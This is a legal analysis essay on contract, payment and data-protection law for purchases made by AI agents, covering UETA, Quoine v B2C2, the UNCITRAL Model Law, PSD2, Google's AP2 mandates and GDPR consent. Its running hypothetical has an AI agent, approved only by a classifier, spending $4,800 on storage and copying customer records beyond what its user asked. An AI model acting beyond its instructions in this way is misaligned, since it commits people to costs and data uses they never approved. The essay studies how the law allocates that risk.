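The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model statute for state legislatures. It was written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers the states appoint to draft laws for all of them. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted UETA, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Proskauer. New York has its own statute.

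UETA was meant only to stop people from challenging a deal because it was electronic, and it left the ordinary rules of contract alone. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this agreement from the circumstances. A company that sells storage through a website has plainly agreed.

An AI agent that orders storage overnight is an electronic agent under section 2, which covers any automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, "without review or action by an individual". A classifier's approval doesn't count as review under the statute, because an individual is a human being.

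Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. A program can also make a contract with a person, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that the click will complete a purchase. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The employer therefore can't escape the order merely by proving that nobody was awake to review it. But section 14 provides only that a contract "may" be formed this way, so the employer can still raise other objections.

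Section 9 deals with whose act the order was. An electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments extend this to the acts of the person's human agents and electronic agents. The drafters give three examples of purchase orders that count as a person's own:

- The person types their name on an e-mailed order.
- An employee, acting with authority, types the employer's name on one.
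- The person's computer, which they have programmed to reorder goods when stock falls to a certain level, issues one in their name.

The $4,800 order combines the last two examples, since an employee used a program to act for the employer. The employee example specifies that the employee had authority, so whether the engineer had actual or apparent authority still matters under section 9. If the engineer had neither, the employer can argue that the order was the engineer's act and not its own.

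The comments also rule out attributing an order to the machine instead of the person "operating or programing" it. In 1999 one company often did both, but now a developer trains the model, an administrator writes rules for it and an engineer types the task. The drafters' introduction gives better guidance because it explains that a machine's actions bind its user. If an agent orders a year of storage, the buyer is therefore its user, not the developer.

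Some contracts also need a signature. Many states, for instance, won't enforce a contract that nobody could perform within a year without a signed record, so a three-year storage plan would need one. UETA accepts any electronic sound, symbol or process as a signature if a person adopts it "with the intent to sign". It is hard to say who had that intent when a program ticked the box. The drafters' example of the reordering computer suggests that they would attribute it to the person who set the program to work, since they treat the name on its orders as that person's signature.

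Federal law overlaps with these rules. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not explain when an action is attributable. In New York, that depends on the state's own law, and elsewhere it depends on section 9 and the law of agency.

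### When the program departs from its instructions

Section 10 of UETA, which might at first seem to help the employer, covers changes and errors that occur when one party transmits a record to another. In the drafters' example, a buyer means to order 100 widgets. A change occurs if the buyer's system alters the figure to 1,000 on its way to the seller, and an error occurs if the buyer types 1,000 by accident.

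Three rules then apply in order. First, if the parties had agreed on a security procedure for detecting such problems and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the faulty record if the other would have detected the fault by following the procedure too. Second, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent is protected if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. To qualify, the individual must notify the other side promptly, return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. Third, in all other cases, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern.

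According to the drafters' comments, the rule for individuals covers only human error, so a shopper can't use it when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. The drafters call an error by the electronic agent itself a "system error" and send the dispute to one of the other two rules. The engineer also never dealt with the storage company's website, because the AI agent did so on the buyer's behalf.

The rule would fit better if the seller supplied the AI agent. Suppose the storage company's AI sales assistant asks how much space a customer needs, and the customer types 100 terabytes instead of 10. If the assistant places the order without first showing it to the customer, the customer can probably get out of the contract.

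The remaining ground for escaping the engineer's order is the law of mistake. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which summarizes American contract law, defines a mistake as a belief that doesn't match the facts. A party who alone was mistaken can escape a contract only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, it seriously affected the bargain, and the party did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

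The employer would struggle with nearly every step of a mistake defense. It is unclear what the employer was mistaken about. The engineer expected the AI agent to delete some files, and the law generally treats a poor prediction as bad judgment, not a mistake of fact. A court might also hold that someone who leaves a program running, knowing it will make choices nobody has seen, has accepted the risk of those choices. The storage company also had no reason to suspect a mistake, because many businesses buy a year of storage.

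### Whether a machine approval is a security procedure

The classifier looks like a way to catch errors, so either side might argue that section 10 of UETA applies to it as a security procedure. UETA defines a security procedure as one used to verify that a record, signature or performance comes from a specific person, or to detect changes or errors in the information in a record. Passwords, encryption and a phone call to confirm an order all qualify.

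The approving classifier treats the messages in the session as the user's without verifying who sent them. If an intruder had typed the instruction at the engineer's desk, the classifier would have compared the order with the intruder's words.

Detecting errors is closer to what the classifier does. If the engineer had asked for one terabyte and the AI agent had entered ten, a classifier that compared the order with the request might have caught the mistake. But developers did not build these classifiers to check forms for mistakes, and the information in the $4,800 order may have contained no error. The order accurately stated what the AI agent had decided to buy, so a court would have to interpret "error" generously to find one in the record.

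Even if the classifier did qualify as a security procedure, the employer would gain little. The drafters gave security procedures no special legal force, so a procedure only helps to prove where a record came from or what was in it. Here that helps the storage company, because a log showing that the classifier approved the order during the engineer's session is good evidence that the order came from that session and not from a hacker. The rule that lets a party avoid a faulty record also applies only if both sides agreed on the procedure, and the storage company has probably never heard of the classifier.

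Companies that trade regularly could make such an agreement. Suppose the employer agreed to run a classifier on every order, and the storage company agreed to telephone a named manager about any order above $1,000. If the AI agent's order then contained an error, and the storage company skipped a call that would have exposed it, the employer could avoid the order. If instead the employer had switched off the classifier and the storage company had made its call, the storage company might be entitled to withdraw.

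*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a digital record of who delegated what to an AI agent, and compares this record to an agreed security procedure. The comparison suits such a record better than a classifier, because the seller can check the record before accepting an order. The U.S. Code limits how a state could reward this technology. A state that departs from the 1999 text of UETA may not give greater legal effect to one specific technology for creating or authenticating electronic records.

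Under section 10, the chance to correct an error has to come from the other party's electronic agent and reach the individual who made the error. The drafters' example is a confirmation screen that shows buyers what they are about to order. A machine approval doesn't meet these requirements either. The classifier was on the buyer's side, and it gave the engineer no chance to correct anything.

### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

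The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, a test that is hard to apply when both sides are programs. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. B2C2 was a trading firm whose software traded there without human involvement.

In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some of its systems after changing passwords, and its own trading program stopped placing orders, which soon left the exchange with few offers. Its software wrongly classified some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little security for their loans, and it began buying ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, whose program was written to fall back on about 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked the market data to calculate a proper price. The customers paid roughly 250 times the market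 price of about 0.04 bitcoin, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because of the customers' mistake.

The majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the finding for B2C2. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), the judges examined the state of mind of the person who wrote B2C2's program, from the time he wrote it until the trades. They asked whether he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the 10-bitcoin price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short, and he had not foreseen what happened at Quoine.

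Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Quoine was entitled to reverse the trades.

The majority's test suits a program whose author chose the disputed price much better than it suits an AI agent, whose developer trained a general model without considering storage contracts and whose user typed a sentence without considering a price. Suppose that the storage company also sells through an AI agent, and that the user's agent writes to it, "I only need somewhere to put these files until tomorrow morning." The seller's agent sells it a year of storage. Nobody at the storage company knew about the misunderstanding or had planned to exploit one, so the buyer would probably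 lose under the majority's test, even though a reasonable salesperson who had read the message would have spotted the problem. Lord Mance's approach seems better for AI agents, because otherwise a seller could avoid knowing about buyers' mistakes by replacing its sales staff with software.

### Moffatt, and what courts have yet to decide

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited in discussions of AI and contracts, but it decided a narrower question. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline did not allow such claims after travel.

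A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for a careless statement. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the terms of one. The case is useful to customers misled by a company's program, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a program can commit its user to a purchase.

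No court appears to have ruled on whether a purchase by a modern AI agent binds its user. The Amazon litigation may produce a related decision. Amazon now relies more on contract law, so a court might have to decide whether shoppers accept terms that only their AI agents have encountered.

### Newer rules for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model commercial laws for countries to adopt, approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. Unlike UETA's drafters, UNCITRAL's members had modern AI in mind. The law's definition of an automated system expressly includes non-deterministic systems, and the guide assumes that a user may depend on a system that somebody else designed and operates.

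Article 5 has the same effect as section 14 of UETA, so nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 is more precise than section 9. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide lists factors that can identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the storage order, most of these point to the employer. The guide adds that Article 7 doesn't displace agency law, so the engineer's authority remains relevant.

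Under Article 7, a person also can't deny that an action was theirs solely because the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL deals with surprises separately, in the optional Article 8. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

1. The party who used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

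This is close to Lord Mance's approach, since a seller who should have noticed the problem can't profit from it. But an innocent seller can enforce the contract, however strange the AI agent's conduct looks to its user. It is sensible for the user to bear that risk in most business deals, because the user chose the system and could have limited it, while the seller saw only the order.

The Model Law's drafters considered adding a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a program acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment. They left the matter to judges because existing legal requirements vary so much. So the Model Law doesn't settle the disagreement in *Quoine*, except to the extent that a country adopts Article 8.

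#### Consumers and their digital assistants

On April 15, 2025, members of the European Law Institute, an independent organization that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on consumers' use of digital assistants, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules define a digital assistant as an AI application that helps a consumer make or carry out contracts.

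The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes the main provisions of the institute's model rules. Under Article 6, the supplier of an assistant must include a step where the consumer can confirm or object to a contract, or let the consumer opt out. Under Article 22, an assistant's action may not count as the consumer's if it departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect. This rule can prevent a surprising action from being attributed to the user, whereas UNCITRAL attributes the action to the user and then considers whether the seller may rely on it.

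At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that this could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also questioned whether the institute really treats assistants as tools, since some of its rules resemble agency law. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the legal certainty the rules offer but feared that some obligations were rigid enough to hold back innovation. Tang's objection has some merit. A shop can't see what a customer told an assistant, and if it has already sent the goods, it may bear a loss it couldn't have prevented. The confirmation step in Article 6 is a less burdensome protection because it catches unexpected behavior before anyone has relied on it.

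#### Terms that businesses can adopt themselves

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses that companies could put into a framework agreement or the rules of an online marketplace without waiting for legislation. It is a working draft from May 2026, and the European Law Institute has not adopted it.

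The draft gives three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the limits in the parties' contract, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the limits or objectives the user set. For example, if the employer's contract with the storage company capped automated orders at $1,000, a $4,800 order would be unexpected under the first definition, and the storage company would know it. If the cap appeared only in the employer's own settings, the order would be unexpected under the third definition, but the storage company might have had no way to find out. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner reduce that risk by requiring each party to match its settings to the contract.

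They also offer four ways to deal with an unexpected outcome:

- The user is not bound.
- The user may object promptly, and the two parties then review the action together.
- The user is not bound and must give prompt notice, but may choose to accept the action after all.
- The user is not bound if it gives prompt notice, and is bound if it doesn't.

A seller should be wary of the option to accept, because a buyer whose AI agent made an unexpected purchase could check whether prices had risen before deciding whether to keep it. The need for prompt notice limits this opportunity. The last version is fairer because the seller quickly learns whether the sale stands, and the buyer's silence is enough to decide that.

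#### How far the new rules have spread

The Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner expect that to take time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* that, in August 2025, the European Commission was considering whether to build it into EU law or use softer tools such as recommendations and voluntary contract terms. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another route, a model law to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's more recent texts.

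In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission has not replaced the 1999 act. None of the four acts it approved at its 2026 annual meeting deals with AI agents, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). The commission's *Study Committees* page lists a group on state governments' use of AI, which is a different subject.

### Whether the 1999 rules are enough

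Some lawyers think the existing statutes are adequate. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that the useful question is when a person's earlier delegation, together with the AI agent's later actions, amounts to assent to the terms of a particular deal. Courts don't have to decide whether a machine has intentions or legal personality, it argues, because the law has long attached consequences to non-human mechanisms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* likewise suggests that purchases by a consumer's AI agent can be valid transactions under UETA.

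An older case supports this view. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a car policy that its computer had reinstated after an accident. The judges refused to let the company blame the computer for its employees' errors.

But they reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to, and UETA's drafters began from a similar assumption. The drafters described an electronic agent as working within its "preset programming", and the computer in their example reorders goods within limits its owner chose. They wrote that intention comes from the programming and use of a machine, and in their example they could point to a person who had decided in advance what the machine would buy. The engineer had made no such decision, and nobody had chosen the new terms in Gervais and Nay's negotiations.

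According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, a seller has less reason to infer that a customer wanted a particular purchase when an AI agent makes it. When a customer logs in and clicks "buy" themselves, the seller can assume that the account and the click both belong to that person.

UETA's drafters wrote that electronic agents might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly, so a judge who applies UETA to an AI agent is doing what they expected. That invitation distinguishes UETA from the 1986 federal hacking statute. In the Amazon case, Ballard Spahr (2026) reported, Judge John Hinderaker warned of unintended consequences if courts extend the hacking statute to AI agents.

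On balance, the 1999 act is good enough for the questions it was written to answer. Under it, a user can't escape a contract on the ground that no person reviewed it, or treat the program as the buyer. The drafters left everything else to the law of mistake, which is weaker here because it depends on the beliefs and knowledge of people who may have had none about the transaction. An American version of UNCITRAL's Article 8 would help, because its test is what each side could reasonably have expected. Judges could also reach much the same result without new legislation, since under the Restatement it already matters whether the other side had reason to know of a mistake.

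### The $4,800 order

If the AI agent placed the order in the employer's name at the storage company's normal price, and the engineer had actual or apparent authority to buy storage, the employer is very probably bound. An electronic agent placed the order for someone who could commit the employer, and the lack of human review is no defence. The employer's remaining argument is that the AI agent did something nobody expected.

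| Rule | When a surprised buyer can escape | The storage order |
|---|---|---|
| American law of mistake | The buyer made a basic mistake, did not bear the risk of it, and the seller caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcement would be unconscionable. | Binding, because the order looked normal. |
| *Quoine*, majority | The seller's programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept, and meant to exploit this. | Binding. |
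| *Quoine*, Lord Mance | A reasonable trader who learned of the deal would see an obvious and serious mistake. | Binding. |
| UNCITRAL, Article 8 | The buyer could not reasonably have expected the action, and the seller knew or should have known this. | Binding, even if the employer could not have expected it. |
| European Law Institute, consumer rules | The assistant departed from the consumer's reasonable expectations. | No help to a business. A person who had asked an assistant to tidy a home computer might escape. |

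If the order looked odd, the outcome would depend on which rule applied. If the AI agent had bought a thousand identical one-year plans within a minute, the storage company should have suspected a fault, and the employer would have a good case under the American rule, Lord Mance's approach or Article 8. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, the employer would still have to show what the website's programmer had in mind.

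If the engineer had no authority of either kind, the employer is probably not bound unless it ratifies the order. The storage company might then sue the engineer, because a person who makes a contract in someone else's name usually implicitly promises that they have authority to do so. Using a program to fill in the form is unlikely to protect the engineer, since section 9 treats the program as a tool of the person using it.

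A binding order also includes the storage company's terms, and section 14 leaves their content to ordinary contract law. American courts usually enforce online terms if the website gave reasonable notice of them and the customer acted in a way that showed agreement. The engineer saw no terms, but a company normally can't avoid a form it sent an employee to sign just because the manager never read it. A court will probably treat an AI agent's click much the same way, at least for ordinary terms such as the price and the length of the plan. It may hesitate to enforce a harsh clause that a human buyer would have questioned. The classifier's approval adds little, because the classifier may never have received the terms.

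The employer should read those terms quickly, because they may allow a new customer to cancel. Under section 15 of UETA, an electronic message is received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if nobody knows it is there. If the terms allow 24 hours from receipt to cancel, and the storage company e-mailed a confirmation to the employer's purchasing address at three in the morning, the 24 hours began then, even though the engineer was asleep.

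## Where the law asks for a person's own consent

The storage contract can bind the employer even though nobody there agreed to that order, because the law attributes the AI agent's act to its user. Under some statutes, however, a court has to find that a particular person agreed, such as the holder of a bank account or the subject of a personal record. In the invented case, these statutes could apply to the $4,800 payment (act 2) and to the customer records that the AI agent copied to the new storage (act 3).

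### Unauthorized transfers in American law

Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card purchases. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorized transfer usually gets most or all of the money back, so a great deal depends on the definition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), whose wording the current rule keeps, a transfer is unauthorized if three things are true:

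1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

As an exception, if a consumer gives someone an "access device", that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make them. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, gives debit cards, PINs and telephone transfer codes as examples of access devices. It also applies the exception to people who go beyond their instructions. If a woman lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $400, she is liable for all of it. But a withdrawal is unauthorized if a thief robs her of the card or tricks her into handing it over.

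An AI agent fits this scheme badly because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. If the AI agent is a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer and the first condition is not met. If the developer initiated it through its servers, the first condition is met, but a consumer who saved a debit card in the developer's product has probably given the developer the access device. The consumer loses either way, even if the AI agent ignored a clear spending limit. The exception makes sense for the brother, because his sister knows him and can ask him for the money, but it is harsh here because few consumers can judge how reliably an AI agent follows instructions.

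Regulation E is stricter about "preauthorized" transfers, which recur at regular intervals. These require a written authorization that the consumer has signed or "similarly authenticated". An electronic signature is enough, so a consumer can agree online to monthly debits by a storage company. If an AI agent ticks the box because a classifier allowed it to, the classifier's decision does not count as the consumer's signature.

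### Consent and authentication in the European Union

The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, now governs payments in the EU. A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a third directive (PSD3) will replace it (PwC, 2026). Matt Berryman, who works in payments, reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that the Council, where national governments vote, adopted both texts on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to give them a second reading, so neither was law yet. Most of the regulation will apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, so PSD2 will probably govern payments until 2028.

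Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the form that the payer and the bank agreed. The consent can cover one payment or a series. Article 97 adds strong customer authentication, which requires the bank to check at least two of the following: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also tie the check to a specific amount and payee, so a fraudster can't use a customer's approval of €40 for a bookshop to send €4,000 elsewhere. Some payments are exempt, including many online payments of up to €30.

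An AI agent that had the customer's password and could read codes sent to the customer's phone might pass the check, but that wouldn't show the bank whether the customer had consented to the purchase. Under Article 72, a record that someone used the customer's card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. The new regulation would require more of banks. According to *The monitoring you have to prove* (Berryman, 2026), a bank whose customer had passed a card check would still owe a refund under the compromise text if it couldn't show that its own fraud monitoring had run.

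Merchants can take some payments without a fresh check, such as a subscription fee that the customer agreed to earlier. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, concluded that an AI agent's purchase couldn't count as one of these "merchant-initiated transactions" under the Council's text if the customer had asked for it, because the customer then triggered the payment. The customer must also give the mandate to the merchant, and people who use AI agents normally give their instructions to the agent. Labelling the payment as merchant-initiated in the card system doesn't help, since the label is only the sender's claim.

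A customer can still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself, with strong authentication if the customer sets it up remotely and the payment provider is involved. A customer could use such a mandate to let one storage company charge for extra space as needed, but not to let an AI agent choose among storage companies overnight.

### How a signed mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of AP2's principles. Under this principle, a payment should not depend on a language model's interpretation of what the user meant, which is what an approving classifier provides.

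AP2 relies instead on mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the user will be away when the AI agent buys something, the process works as follows:

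1. The user describes the task, and the AI agent turns it into conditions, such as acceptable products, permitted shops and a budget.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model, shows the user the conditions. The user confirms their identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and agrees.
3. The trusted surface signs two "open" mandates that contain the conditions. These also contain the AI agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
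4. The user leaves. The AI agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a statement of what is in it and what it costs.
5. The AI agent signs two "closed" mandates for that cart. Each includes a hash, a short code computed from the shop's statement, which would no longer match if anyone changed the statement.
6. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandates against the conditions and issues a token for the purchase. The shop checks the cart in the same way, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to that cart.
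7. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all these checks. The AI agent must not present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the last one. This rule is meant to stop it from buying twice on the same permission. A shop that can't tell whether a cart meets the conditions can call the user back to decide. A user who is present throughout sees the final cart and approves it directly.

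AP2 also allows the signature in step 3 to come from a key that belongs to the AI agent's provider instead of the user. The signature then proves only that the provider vouches for the user's agreement, which the provider has an interest in doing if there is a dispute over a bad purchase.

### Whether the mandate is consent or evidence of it

One argument for treating a signed mandate as consent is that people already pay bills this way. A customer signs a direct debit once, and the electricity company then collects a different amount each month without asking again. PSD2 lets the payer and the bank choose the form of consent, so they could choose a signed mandate. An AP2 mandate with a list of products and a budget is narrower than many direct debits. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*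 (2026) that commerce through AI agents needs human authorization and limits that others can verify cryptographically.

However, AP2 provides only "supporting evidence" to help payment networks decide who is accountable, and its specification doesn't cover how disputes are resolved. The AI agent drafts the conditions, so a hurried user may sign conditions that reflect the agent's misunderstanding. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and shoppers are unlikely to read more carefully. A valid signature may also come from someone else who has the user's unlocked phone.

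Direct debits don't entirely support the first view either. EU law accepts a payer's consent to an unknown sum. But under Article 76 of PSD2, the payer can get a refund of a payment that the payee initiated if the authorization didn't state the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected.

The better view is that the user consents to the conditions by signing, and the mandate is evidence of that consent. If a purchase clearly meets the conditions, requiring anything more would make consent in advance impossible. The difficult disputes will be about wishes that are hard to turn into conditions. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the number and the price, but if the AI agent lists seats in row 40 as acceptable and the user signs without looking at a seating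 plan, even a flawless mandate is weak evidence that the user agreed to row 40.

A mandate that counts as consent may still not satisfy the separate rule on authentication. If an open mandate sets only a budget and several permitted shops, a European bank has no specific amount or payee to link the authentication to.

### What regulators and the card industry have said

In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, was planning a framework for AI agents in finance. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the framework would cover an agent's identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

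Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reported that the FCA is mainly concerned about AI agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities require authorisation, which here means a licence from the regulator, not the customer's permission. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported that the FCA wants clear limits on AI agents and has described good and poor practice. This guidance doesn't change British payment law, which derives from PSD2 and still requires the payer's consent.

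In the United States, the CFPB appears not to have said how Regulation E's definition applies to AI agents. Banks there may also be unable to see what a shopper authorized, even when they can see what the AI agent spent, according to a report from a banking conference in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind chip card standards, has released a draft framework that would let the companies involved in an AI agent's card payment find out what the consumer had allowed, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). If banks get that information, they will find it harder to say that they couldn't have known about a limit.

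### The payment for the storage

Regulation E doesn't protect the employer in act 2, because the rule covers only natural persons whose accounts are mainly for personal, family or household purposes (CFPB, 2016).

Whether a business must bear a charge under American payment law mostly depends on the engineer's authority. If the employer paid by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code usually applies. The bank can charge the employer for a payment order that the employer authorized or that binds it under agency law. The bank can usually also charge for an unauthorized order if it followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The classifier isn't such a procedure unless the bank agreed to it. If the AI agent used a company credit card, federal law limits liability for "unauthorized use", but use by someone with actual, implied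 or apparent authority doesn't qualify. An engineer who regularly buys storage with that card probably has at least one of these kinds of authority.

PSD2 protects companies as well as consumers, though a company can agree with its bank to give up some of that protection. If the employer used an ordinary card from a European bank, the bank would probably have sent an approval request to the cardholder's phone, and the order would have waited until morning. Some dedicated corporate payment systems are exempt from this approval step, so a large company could lack the safeguard without the engineer knowing.

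#### If the payer is a consumer

Suppose that a parent types "free up space" on a home computer before going to bed, and the AI agent spends $480 from the parent's bank account on a year of storage.

If the parent saved a debit card in the product, Regulation E probably gives no right to a refund from the bank. The parent has a better argument if the AI agent found the card number in an old e-mail, because the parent never gave the agent the card. But the parent would still have to show that another person, presumably the developer, initiated the payment, and that the parent received no benefit from the storage. The lack of benefit becomes harder to show as the parent keeps more family photos there.

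A signed mandate with a $50 limit ought to have stopped the purchase. If the check failed, the mandate would be strong proof that the AI agent lacked actual authority, but it might not help against the bank, because the exception for access devices covers people who exceed their authority. The parent's best reply would be that the only means of payment the AI agent ever received was a token for purchases up to $50.

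Under PSD2, the parent is in a much stronger position. If the agreed form of consent is approval in the bank's app and nobody approved the payment, it was unauthorized, whatever the parent typed to the AI agent. A parent who had given the AI agent the app's password might have broken the duty to keep it safe, which can affect who bears the loss.

### Consent to the use of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could apply to act 3 if, for example, the employer has an office in the EU or sells to people in France. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, which the person gives by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds several conditions:

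- The organization that decides how to use the data, called the controller, must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.
- If the request is part of a longer document, the controller must set it apart and write it in plain language.
- The person can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.
- Consent may not be free if a company insists on it as the price of a service that doesn't need the data.

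Article 7 distinguishes consent from proof of consent more clearly than payments law does. Even with a signed record, a controller doesn't have consent if the person didn't know what they were agreeing to.

#### Consenting through software

A person can consent through software that passes on their choice. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, list choosing technical settings as one way to consent. A user who decides that one news website may use their reading history for recommendations, and tells an AI agent to enter that choice, has probably consented. But if the user had said only "get me past the pop-ups" and the agent had clicked "accept all" on forty websites, the user wouldn't know who was collecting what, so the agreement would be neither specific nor informed.

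The deployer's classifier is less closely tied to the customer than that AI agent is, because the company that wants to use the data runs it. In *Orange Romania* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered phone contracts which stated that customers had agreed to let the company keep copies of their identity documents. The company's sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customers signed. The court held that such a contract couldn't demonstrate valid consent. A classifier that approves a transfer on a customer's behalf does much the same thing as the sales staff did, except that the customer doesn't see the form.

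A classifier can still enforce consent that customers have given. If the employer keeps a list of customers who agreed to share their data with a research partner, a classifier could block any transfer that includes anyone else's data. The permission would come from the customers, and the classifier would only check the list.

#### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025.

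Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply to act 3, because copying records to a backup doesn't change a customer's rights or circumstances. If the AI agent had instead freed up space by closing the accounts of customers who hadn't logged in for two years, including some who had paid for access, that decision would have had legal effects. The classifier's approval wouldn't take the decision outside Article 22, because adding a second program doesn't make it any less automated.

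A person's approval may not be enough either if they merely go along with a program. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated scores by computer, and lenders decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. An employer would have only a weak defence if its employee approved every account closure the classifier recommended.

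### The customer records

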